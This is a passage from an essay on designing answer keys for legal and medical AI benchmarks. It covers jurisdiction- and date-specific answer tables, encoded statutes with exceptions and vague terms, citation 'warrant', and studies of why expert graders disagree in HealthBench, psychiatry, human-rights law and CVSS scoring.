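By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model names and the prompt were the same. On the insurance cases, GPT-5.4 went from 56 out of 58 to 74 out of 74 on an enlarged set, and both versions of Opus also had perfect scores. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it didn't reason before answering. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 right and Opus 4.7 got 18. These are small gaps on questions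 designed to cause errors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The engine's own encoded rules served as the answer key for the 225 cases, so its perfect score is not evidence that it understands law better. The study has other weaknesses, most of which Simpson and colleagues disclose. They wrote 20 of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed. The first author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance answers, and no insurance specialist checked them. They withdrew a finding about reasoning effort that they couldn't reproduce, and corrected one model's score from 3 to 7 out of 11 after finding that their software had cut off its responses.

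A fairer comparison used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks written by other people. Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the engine applied the rule, and together they got 94.8 percent right. Sonnet alone got 91.8 percent and Opus 4.7 got 92.6. GPT-5.4 did far worse, but mainly because of the prompt format. The gain of two or three points over Sonnet and Opus is believable and modest, and it came from a pipeline whose rules the company had written and tuned for each task.

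The method is more important for benchmark builders than the scores. Because Simpson and colleagues had encoded the rules, they could write cases on either side of each threshold and trace every error to a particular exception. Testing a handful of typical applicants labeled "eligible" or "not eligible" would have revealed almost no errors.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

Critics of conditional keys object that no list of exceptions is complete. Legislatures add new ones, courts recognise others, and nobody foresees some cases. An incomplete key can also lower the best response's score. Suppose the key lists California's evidence exception but not the federal ban on recording for a criminal purpose. A model that mentions both has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, while a model that mentions only the evidence exception has an F1 of 1.

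Default logic was designed for incomplete lists of exceptions, so a new exception can be added without changing the existing rules. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, the documentation for another legal programming language, argues that this is practical because most amendments change an exception. A coder can add one "unless" clause instead of reworking a merged formula from scratch. Legalese has a product to promote, but the point holds for any answer key that keeps its exceptions separate.

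Writing the conditions into the answer key makes the key easier to repair, because a lawyer can see what a written list leaves out, as with a rubric. Someone still has to notice the gap. Graders can help by setting aside any condition that a response states and the key lacks, and having a lawyer look it up before deducting points.

### Vague terms and discretion

The code above treats "confidential" as a fact that someone supplies, but nobody can be sure whether it applies to the speakerphone call in the half-empty café, which falls in Hart's penumbra. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, accepts that encoding suits only areas of law with precise rules instead of broad standards, where people value clarity highly and the same structures recur. Merigoux and colleagues likewise limit Catala to areas such as taxes, benefits and pensions, where officials aren't generally expected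 to use judgment.

A key can still contain a vague term if it gives the answer for each reading of that term. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023), in *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)*, built a system that does this and tested it on the rules for awarding secondary-school places in Madrid. Applicants get priority if, among other things, they live in the school's district. Officials may reassign pupils across districts in the event of force majeure, such as a storm that closes a school, but the rules don't list what counts as force majeure.

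s(LAW) handles this with a pair of rules: force majeure holds unless it is shown not to, and it doesn't hold unless it is shown to. Each rule blocks the other, so the program finds two consistent versions of the facts and can reason from both. One applicant in the test comes from a large family, but lives outside the district and has no brother or sister at the school. The system answers that the applicant may get a place, and prints the reason, including the line that it has assumed force majeure. When the researchers ruled that assumption out, it found no way for the applicant to get one.

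The system treats missing documents the same way. For an applicant who may or may not receive a certain benefit, it can show which assumptions lead to a place and which don't. For the café call, a key built this way would list secret recording in California as illegal if the call counts as confidential and legal if it doesn't.

Discretion looks similar to a vague term but needs different grading. Madrid's schools may award some points on criteria of their own. In the test, s(LAW) allows one school to favour foreign students but rejects another school's preference for an ethnic group as racial discrimination. Arias and colleagues explain that Spanish judges may review whether officials applied a term like "force majeure" correctly, but may not second-guess a choice between lawful options. So "yes" is the right answer if a user asks whether a school may favour foreign students, but no legal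 rule determines whether it will. With a vague term, a court would eventually choose one reading, and the answer key should mark the question as open.

s(LAW) lists the possible answers but not how likely a court is to choose each of them. A builder who wants an estimate could attach a soft label to the vague term and keep the rest of the rule exact. *XAI-LAW* (2026) tries another source of evidence. It encodes articles of the Italian penal code and uses a learning program to find rules that explain how judges decided past cases.

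### Encoding is interpretation

Translating a statute into rules takes skilled work, and the translator may have to settle questions that the legislature left open. Lawsky gives an example in a later article, which Marks (2026) reviews in *SSRN Review & Roundup*. Section 121 reduces the tax exemption for people who sell their home early for certain reasons, such as a new job. For some married couples, the text doesn't make clear whether to reduce each spouse's $250,000 separately or the couple's $500,000 as a whole.

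Suppose one spouse has lived in the home for the required two years and the other for only one. Reducing each spouse's amount separately gives $250,000 + $125,000 = $375,000. Reducing the joint amount based on the shorter stay gives $500,000 × 1/2 = $250,000. The usual ways of resolving conflicts between provisions don't help, because Congress passed both at the same time and neither is more specific. The tax authorities' forms use the separate method, so a coder can follow them. Where no official guidance exists, the coder has to choose a method or leave the rule out.

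Lawsky argues that coders shouldn't make that choice, because they have no legal authority to, and that the code should flag the conflict instead. Lawsky also shows how Catala can set out both branches. For an answer key, that means storing $375,000 and $250,000 with the reading that leads to each, and noting that the tax authorities use the reading that gives $375,000.

The objection also applies to every other kind of key. Someone who writes "true" beside the sentence about phone calls has also interpreted the law, without recording how. With a formal key, a reader can at least check those choices clause by clause. But code looks more certain than it is. Simpson and colleagues are careful to guarantee only that their engine applies the encoded rule correctly, not that the rule matches the statute.

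The objection about cost is harder to answer. Simpson and colleagues call writing the rules the bottleneck, even when language models produce the drafts. But one encoded statute can supply the answers to hundreds of items. Encoding can also expose mistakes elsewhere. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the French government's own calculator while encoding the rules for family benefits. A builder with a small budget could encode only the statutes behind the most consequential questions, and have two lawyers do it independently. Running both versions on the same invented cases would show where they differ, and each difference would be either a slip to correct or a second reading of the statute to store.

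## A separate answer for each jurisdiction and date

Most people who ask whether they may record a call need only the current answer for where they live, not the whole statute. If encoding the law is impractical, a builder can keep the question's wording fixed and store one answer for each place and date. For "May I secretly record a confidential conversation I take part in?", the entry for New York in January 2026 is "yes" and the entry for California in the same month is "no". The entry for California in January 1966 is "yes", because the legislature hadn't yet replaced the old law.

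Including the place and date in the question gives it a single answer again. A program can grade each entry as easily as an item in SimpleQA. Only the place or date changes between entries, so if a model does well on New York and badly on California, harder wording can't be the cause. The grader can also check the rest of the table to see whether a wrong answer is right for another place or date.

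### Choosing the questions

Many questions don't need a table. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to find the region-dependent ones among more than 220,000 exam questions. A question qualifies if people in several regions could plausibly ask it and get different correct answers because local rules differ. This test takes priority over their other categories, so a question about the speed limit on Italian motorways counts as region-dependent even though it names the country and has one answer. A question about the capital of Italy doesn't count, because the answer is a fixed fact about one place and not a local rule. On a sample of 100 questions, two human annotators agreed with the model's labels about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of roughly 0.7).

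### Medicaid limits in 51 jurisdictions

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans on low incomes, and each state has its own income limits. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State*, asked two models for three of these limits in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which makes 153 items. Each question gave the date as July 2025 and defined the limit exactly:

- **Pregnancy:** the highest limit for pregnancy coverage under Medicaid or the related children's program, CHIP, including a 5-point allowance.
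- **Infants:** the highest limit for children under one, also including the allowance.
- **Parents:** the published standard for parents and caretakers, without the allowance.

The allowance is an amount of income that officials ignore, equal to 5 percent of the federal poverty level. Some published tables add it to the limit and others don't, so a limit of 200 percent in one table can be 205 percent in another. A question that didn't specify whether the limit includes the allowance would have two correct answers.

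The correct values come from a data book by the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, a federal advisory body. Feng compared the pregnancy and infant values with tables from KFF, a health policy research organization, and 101 of 102 matched. For every item, the answer key also includes the state's value under the other convention and its values in each edition of the data book from 2018 to 2024.

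Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question twice, without search and with little or no reasoning. A program put each response into the first of these classes that fitted:

1. Unreadable.
2. Correct.
3. The same state's value under the other convention.
4. An earlier value from the same state.
5. A federal figure (100, 133 or 138 percent).
6. Another state's current value.
7. A number that matches nothing in the key.

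An item counted as a repeatable error only if the model gave the same wrong number both times. By this measure, Claude gave another state's value for 10 of the 153 items and GPT for 25. For example, GPT answered the question about infants in New Mexico with New York's 405 percent. The question about parents was the hardest, with only 21 to 28 percent of responses correct. The most common repeatable error on that question was an old value from the right state (12 items for Claude and 13 for GPT). Many states set the limit for parents in dollars, so the percentage changes every year.

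A single answer key would mark all of these wrong without distinguishing the kinds of error. The distinction matters when fixing the model, because more recent data would correct an outdated figure but might not stop the model from confusing New Mexico with New York.

The order of the classes affects the count a great deal. Claude gave 41 percent as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That is Iowa's current value, but it was also Oklahoma's own value in 2018, so Feng's program classes it as out of date. A key without Oklahoma's history would have blamed Iowa. Here is how many repeatable errors look like another state's value as the key learns more about the state in the question:

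| What the key holds for that state | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 37 | 47 |
| Also the other convention and three editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
| Also every edition from 2018 to 2024 (the main count) | 10 | 25 |
| Also every other number in the state's rows | 8 | 15 |

Feng says that an incomplete key makes the count three to five times as high, a figure that comes from comparing the first row with the last. The count with an incomplete key is 3.7 times the main count for Claude and 1.9 times the main count for GPT.

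Even the lowest counts may include coincidences. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong guess often matches another jurisdiction's value. The gap between the two models is also uncertain. GPT repeated its answer on 93 percent of items and Claude on 77 percent, so fewer of Claude's errors were eligible. If one match in two tries is enough, the counts are 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models might also do better with search or more time to reason.

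For benchmark builders, the useful result is that outdated answers belong in the key too, labelled as outdated.

### Omissions in an official table

A federal body had already compiled the numbers in Feng's table. LaborBench (Hariri and Ho, 2025) takes its answer key from a much larger official source, about 200 pages of tables that the US Department of Labor publishes comparing the states' laws on unemployment insurance. The department's attorneys spend more than six months of each year on the comparison. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench, such as whether Alabama may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefit.

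They tested survey tools from the two big legal publishers, Westlaw and LexisNexis, and a research system called STARA. STARA splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each one relies on, and has a language model judge which provisions answer the question. In the table below, precision and recall are for "yes" answers.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
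|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best system in the 2025 study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

(The abstract gives the 2025 system 70 percent instead of 66.)

The last row exists because Afane and colleagues rechecked the statutes. In 181 cases, STARA's answer was "yes" and the key's was "no". They concluded that the attorneys had missed a provision in 135 of those cases. For example, the official table listed financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep overpaid benefits, but the statute also allows it when the person wasn't at fault and recovering the money would be unfair. For Michigan, the attorneys had missed provisions on nine of 31 questions. States often use different words for the same idea, or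 put the crucial phrase in a definition, so a keyword search can miss the provision.

The rise from 83 to 92 percent calls for some caution because STARA's developers are among the authors, who rechecked all of STARA's apparent errors but only a few of its competitors'. On three sample questions, they upheld seven of STARA's nine disputed "yes" answers, three of eight from Lexis+ AI and five of 47 from Westlaw AI. Correcting the key for the competitors' upheld answers would therefore raise their scores too, though probably by less. Correcting a key only where one tool disagrees with it can't lower that tool's score. Nobody rechecked the entries where STARA and the attorneys both said "no", so the key may have further gaps.

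Some of the corrections are also matters of judgment. Minnesota was added to the list of states that help unemployed people start businesses because it runs a "functionally equivalent" program under another name. A rule that lets only people with a documented impairment look for part-time work counts as a "yes" on whether part-time job searches are acceptable, an oversimplification that a more detailed key would avoid. Still, the omissions seem real, since STARA cites a provision that anyone can look up for each "yes".

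Other disputes arose because the questions were too vague. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and the benchmark didn't specify whether expired rules count. The attorneys had also included regulations and official interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes, so it was bound to miss some entries. A table needs to specify its date and which kinds of law it covers. The official table also didn't cite the provisions behind its entries.

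### Wrong options from other jurisdictions

A table can also supply convincing wrong answers. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared China, California and Germany on 55 legal issues. For each issue and jurisdiction, they wrote a rule record with a short summary of the rule, its normal outcome and its legal authorities. They then varied the facts of each issue seven ways without naming any country, which gave 385 scenarios and eventually 6,149 questions.

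In one scenario, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. Each rule is a plausible wrong answer to a question about either of the other two jurisdictions. Yang and colleagues built many of their wrong options by swapping rules in this way, and others by reversing the outcome or stating a rule too broadly. A model with only general knowledge of the law on minors' contracts can't dismiss these options as absurd.

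The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model gives the outcome in one named jurisdiction. In the second, it chooses among ready-made combinations of outcomes for all three jurisdictions. In the third, it assigns outcomes from a pool to the jurisdictions.

| Model | One jurisdiction | Choose a combination | Assign each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
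| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

The last column may not fully support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models recognise plausible outcomes but often attach them to the wrong legal system. GPT-5.6 got each jurisdiction right about half the time (47 to 51 percent) and all three right 44 percent of the time, so when it failed, it usually failed on all three. A model that had only confused China with Germany would still get California right. Trouble with the task format could cause failures on all three.

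The near-perfect scores in the first two columns are partly due to how the team chose the questions. It kept a question only if three language models, working separately, agreed on the answer and cited matching authorities, so questions that confuse current models were unlikely to be included. Legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions.

### Medical guidance by region and edition

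National guidelines can give doctors different instructions for the same patient. For example, suppose a 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a 4.5 percent risk of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years. US guidelines recommend a cholesterol-lowering statin for nearly everyone her age with diabetes. British guidelines recommend routinely offering one only when the risk reaches 10 percent, so a British doctor normally wouldn't start her on it.

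*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) draws its cases from *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference with US and International editions. A Gemini model compared the two editions on 82 topics and turned each real difference into a patient case with two reference answers, which gave 731 pairs. It also compared the December 2025 US edition with the September 2026 one and produced 630 cases on which the guidance had changed. In one, a man with mildly raised blood pressure has an 8.4 percent ten-year risk. The older guidance recommended only lifestyle changes, but a 2025 guideline lowered the threshold for medication from 10 to 7.5 percent, so he now qualifies for drugs.

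Seven Gemini models wrote treatment plans for these cases, and another run of Gemini graded them. The differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report imply these average rates of following the guidance:

| What the models had | US cases | International cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the case and region | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| The edition for that region | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

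A benchmark with only US answers would not have shown the gap. On the cases with changed guidance, the models averaged 70.9 percent unaided. Search added 4.6 points and the new edition added 15. Every model scored lower with the superseded edition than it did unaided, which suggests that a retrieval system with an out-of-date library can be worse than none.

The grader is the weakest part of the study. Physicians agreed with it on 89 percent of 200 other cases, but nobody repeated that check on the regional or updated cases, and Gemini models did the writing, answering and grading. The "International" edition also doesn't represent a single jurisdiction. It draws on British, European, Australasian and even some US guidelines, so a doctor in Brazil couldn't treat its answer as local.

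A medical key should instead name the body that issued each recommendation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* that this is possible on a large scale. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and stored each with its issuer, date, country and strength of evidence. The eight models they tested, all from 2024 or 2025, recognised the content of 71 to 90 percent of the recommendations but could name the guideline for at most 30 percent. The collection isn't yet a table, however, because the recommendations don't answer a common set of questions. Someone would have to match the German advice on a condition with the Canadian advice before a grader could tell that a model had mixed them up.

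### An authority behind each entry

A correct answer with the wrong source is of little use to a lawyer, and it may be correct by luck. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that benchmarks should test whether a legal answer has "warrant". To have warrant, an answer must cite an authority, such as a statute or a court decision, for every claim that could change what the user does. The authority must exist, apply to the user's situation, be in force on the relevant date and support the exact claim. It must also carry the legal weight that the answer gives it, so an answer can't present a dissenting opinion as binding law.

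Suppose someone has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is current and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A grader who checks only that the cited rule exists and is about appeal deadlines will accept the answer, which could make someone give up after 30 days when they still have time to appeal.

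Under this proposal, each entry in the table would include the authority for its answer, and the grader would label how well a response's source supports each claim. The 30-day answer would get "partial support", because the rule covers a narrower claim than the model made. A source from the wrong state or year would be "out of scope". CrossLex gives some evidence that sources are worth checking separately. On questions about one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right outcome 99.6 percent of the time, but its citations scored 60 out of 100 against the key. It may have lost some of those points by citing valid authorities that the key doesn't list.

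Taranukhin and Shwartz haven't yet shown that checking warrant would change which models score best. They wrote all six questions and 18 answers in their pilot themselves, to show that the labels can be told apart. They estimate that 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and concede that hard questions could take longer. They accept that their case would be weaker if the new labels rarely changed the results of existing tests.

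### Keeping the table current

Every entry can go out of date. The Department of Labor tracks 101 features of unemployment law in 50 states, which comes to 5,050 entries to review each year. The problem may be worse in medicine. Of the 354 US topics that Bergamaschi and colleagues used, 140 changed in substance in the nine months between the two editions.

Builders can avoid much of this work by choosing questions for which an official body already publishes regular tables, as Feng did. Software can help with the rest. STARA takes about 50 minutes to survey all 50 states on one question, so a builder could rerun it every few months and send a lawyer only the entries where its answer differs from the key.

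An outdated entry is still useful if it has a date. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend saving a copy of the sources as they stood on that date and adding a new entry when the law changes. Evaluators can then use the old entry to test whether a model can state the earlier law, which matters in disputes about past events.

### Questions that name no place

Users often don't mention where they are, so the grader can't tell which row to use. The language of the question is a poor clue to location. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

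Many medical benchmarks avoid the problem by translating questions and keeping the original answers. Two of them translate a Spanish licensing exam and use Spanish doctors' answers as the key in every language. This is harmless for questions about how a drug works, but not for questions about advice that depends on national guidelines. Even for osteoporosis, a common and well-studied disease, Bui and colleagues found that American doctors estimate fracture risk with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses more than 50.

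Researchers asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. The anthropologists favored adapting it, but the medical professionals and the language-technology researchers were split. Nobody has yet tested which approach leaves patients better off.

If a response states which place it assumes, the grader can check it against that place's row in the table. Taranukhin and Shwartz would also give credit for asking where the user is, but would limit that credit if the response then states a deadline as though the user's location were known.

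### Disputes inside one jurisdiction

A rule with exceptions inside one legal system still needs its conditions stated in the entry, and some entries have no settled answer. In 1998, California's courts were using two tests for a confidential conversation, so anyone filling in a single answer for "California, 1998" would have had to choose between them. Yang and colleagues removed every question with more than one defensible answer, so CrossLex can't show whether a model recognises unsettled law. Romanou and colleagues warn that storing one answer per region can present a single authority's view of a disputed historical event or religious question as fact, and penalise a model for giving a minority view. Taranukhin and Shwartz would mark such entries "unsettled" and reward a response that describes the conflict.

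Some cases also involve more than one row. When the brokers in *Kearney* called California from Atlanta, each state's law gave an answer, but the table couldn't have shown which one governed. The builder needs a separate rule for choosing between them, or a question that specifies which state's law applies.

Court rulings also complicate the dates. When the California Supreme Court chose between the two tests in 2002, it was interpreting a statute that had been in force for decades, so its reading was arguably the law in 1998 too, though no lawyer could have known that then. The entry therefore needs two dates, one for when the events happened and one for when somebody last checked the law. For events in California in 1998, the answer is unsettled if the law was checked in 1998, but follows the court's choice if it is checked today.

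## Why experts disagree and which disagreements can be settled

A builder who marks a table entry "unsettled" assumes that the experts disagree because the law is unclear, not because one of them made a mistake, but it can be hard to tell which is the case. Suppose two lawyers disagree about whether someone may secretly record a call. One of them may have forgotten California's exception for gathering evidence of extortion, in which case an arbiter can point to § 633.5 and correct the label. If the question doesn't say where the caller is, one lawyer may have pictured New York and the other Los Angeles, and naming the state would make them agree. Or both may know that the call took place on speakerphone in a half-empty café in California, and disagree about whether it counts as "confidential". No further fact will settle that, so the builder should record both answers.

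Researchers accept that experts disagree for all of these reasons, but they differ on which is most common. The answer affects whether a builder should spend money on arbiters, better questions or larger panels.

### Missing facts in HealthBench

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations graded by rubric. To test its automated grader, OpenAI had physicians check the same replies against the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply checked against one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of them. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of cases.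 Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, close to the 0.33 for the French lawyers.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8 percent of the variance in the judgments to physicians reacting differently to particular cases, and to the same physician judging differently from one day to the next. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4 percent, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders don't explain the disagreement.

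The 81.8 percent figure overstates the disagreement because the statistical model has no term for the case itself. If both physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference between the replies is still counted in that figure. The disagreement rate implies that roughly 60 percent of the variance comes from physicians giving different answers on the same case.

The most useful result concerns 8,526 cases for which a separate group of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved:

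| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when information was missing, but hardly more often than usual when medicine had no firm answer. This is a reason to supply the missing facts rather than record the physicians' differing views.

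Borgohain and Mariathas are cautious about how much that would achieve, because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement. Physicians agree on most cases of every type, so knowing the type does little to predict whether they will disagree on a given case. But the possible gain is larger than the 3 percent suggests. If supplying the missing facts brought the 28.0 percent down to 13.2, the disagreement rate across all 8,526 cases would fall by almost a third, from 19.2 to 13.3 percent.

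Nobody has shown that supplying the facts would have this effect. Questions with missing facts may also differ from the rest in other ways, and physicians may have graded the replies to them against harder criteria. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1 percent of all cases, so most disagreements have no majority to show which physician holds the unusual view. No physician graded the same case twice, so carelessness could account for much of the remaining disagreement.

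The physicians were also grading replies, not treating patients. Suppose doctors are divided over whether to prescribe a drug, and a reply says so. Two physicians who would treat the patient differently can still agree that the reply meets the criterion "explains that the evidence is mixed". The 13.4 percent therefore means that doctors can agree on what a good answer about uncertain medicine looks like, though they may still disagree about the medicine itself. This is encouraging for anyone writing conditional answers.

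### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After a 90-minute session in which they practised and compared ratings, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

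The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variance in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. Values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

Interviews after the rating suggested why the experts disagreed. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and passed most replies that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances and was the strictest overall.

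The experts differed most on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. C gave a high score only if the model said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help. The experts had already practised together, and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of better judgment. To agree, one of them would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Adjudication also assumes there is a correct answer to find, but as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

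These arguments are reasonable, but the study didn't test them, because nobody adjudicated the disagreements. The dispute over boundaries looks partly resolvable. If the rubric had asked separately whether the reply says it is an AI and whether it suggests professional help, A and C would probably have given the same two answers. They would still have disagreed about how much each should count, but that disagreement is much smaller, and a builder can record it as two sets of weights.

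The study also has only one psychiatrist per philosophy, so it can't separate a philosophy from one person's habits. The experts explained their standards only after rating, so some explanations may be rationalisations. The evidence that C's ratings follow a consistent philosophy is also weaker than it looks, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale but later treat C's high harm scores as meaning more harm. It is therefore unclear whether C found the replies dangerous or safe.

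They also stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the riskiest topics. The average deviation was 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that might encourage suicide, and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

The two medical studies may conflict less than they seem to. HealthBench's physicians answered yes or no to a stated criterion, so their general philosophy of care had little effect on their answers. The psychiatrists rated broad qualities such as empathy on a numerical scale, and what a rating meant depended on their idea of good care. Borgohain and Mariathas found that criteria calling for a value judgment drew only slightly more disagreement than factual ones, which is evidence against this explanation. But all of HealthBench's criteria are more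 specific than "empathy", so they can't show how much raters would disagree on a scale that broad.

### What lawyers highlight

Missing information also seems to matter in law. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the articles that the applicant in each case said the state had violated. For each article, the specialists predicted the outcome and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction. Across the 76 pairs of a case and an article, kappa for the highlighted words averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56.

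With the two specialists' help, the researchers drew up a taxonomy of causes. They then looked for something measurable to stand in for each cause and checked whether agreement was lower where it was present:

| Possible cause | Measurable sign | Agreement when the sign was present |
|---|---|---|
| The law allows more than one interpretation | The judges split their vote | Higher (about 0.34, against 0.22) |
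| The facts are badly told | The statement of facts has many paragraphs | Lower |
| Context is missing | The specialists didn't know exactly what the applicant alleged | Lower |
| The specialists' backgrounds differ | Only one already knew the case | About the same |
| Carelessness or awkward software | Not measured | – |
| A person's views or the case law change over time | Not measured | – |

The researchers tested missing context in two ways. Some allegations were subsidiary. The court's database had omitted them, the team had restored them by hand, and the specialists weren't told which allegation was the main one. Other cases involved Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts. A specialist who thinks the complaint is about delay will highlight dates, while one who thinks it is about access to a lawyer will highlight the police interview. Agreement fell from 0.278 to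 0.086 in one test and from 0.260 to 0.150 in the other.

As in HealthBench, disagreement was higher with missing information but not with real uncertainty. Xu and colleagues suggest that later rulings may have settled the questions that once divided the judges. It is also possible that judges who disagree about the law still consider the same facts important, in which case highlighting would not reveal the dispute. Neither explanation is secure, because the data come from only 76 pairs and two specialists.

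In the French study of implicit citations, the first two annotators disagreed on a third of the items. Among items whose final label was "no", Floro and colleagues' best combination of models wrongly answered "yes" to 14.3 percent of the disputed ones and 8.4 percent of the others. Two-thirds of its false positives (45 of 66) were on disputed items. The models were no less confident on these items, so the gap between their confidence and their accuracy was twice as large as on the rest.

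Either the disputed items are harder or their labels are worse, and the error rates can't show which. In one disputed item, a court said that a copy of a loan agreement was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from Article 1361 of the Civil Code. One annotator said the court was applying that article. The other said it wasn't, because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof. The arbiter agreed with the second annotator, so the model, which was 87 percent sure that the court was applying the article, was marked wrong, but its answer was right if the arbiter was mistaken.

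In 43 percent of the disputes, the arbiter noted that the passage only described facts or repeated a party's claim. Annotators evidently found it hard to tell whether a judge was describing what happened or applying the law to it. Hart's penumbra, which Floro and colleagues cite, may explain some of this difficulty, but so might the short passages annotators were given. A few more paragraphs of the decision could have shown whether the judge went on to apply the rule.

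### Severity scores in security

Computer security has a detailed official system that was designed to prevent this kind of disagreement. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a fixed set of questions about a software flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10, and the score is supposed to be the same whoever does the scoring. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), researchers surveyed 196 people who use the system professionally. They gave inconsistent answers about some of the most common types of flaw, including one that lets a program write outside its allotted memory. The inconsistent answers concerned three questions:

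- From where can the attacker strike (attack vector)?
- Does a victim have to do something first (user interaction)?
- Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component (scope)?

Suppose a flaw in a document reader lets attackers take over a computer when someone opens a malicious file. One evaluator might call this a network attack because the file arrived by email, and another might call it a local attack because the flaw takes effect on the victim's own machine. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, that choice alone changes the score from 8.8 to 7.8.

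Both evaluators know the relevant facts about the flaw and share a philosophy of security, but they interpret the form differently, so a clearer instruction could settle the disagreement. Other inconsistencies may be harder to settle. Participants also disagreed about weaknesses such as a server that reveals which software it runs, and some commented on whether CVSS was suitable for scoring these. Haste may also contribute, since an assessment takes about five minutes on average.

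### Clarifying the rule

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested clearer instructions in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies without discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. They then rewrote the instructions for a task that asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they relabelled the same texts, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

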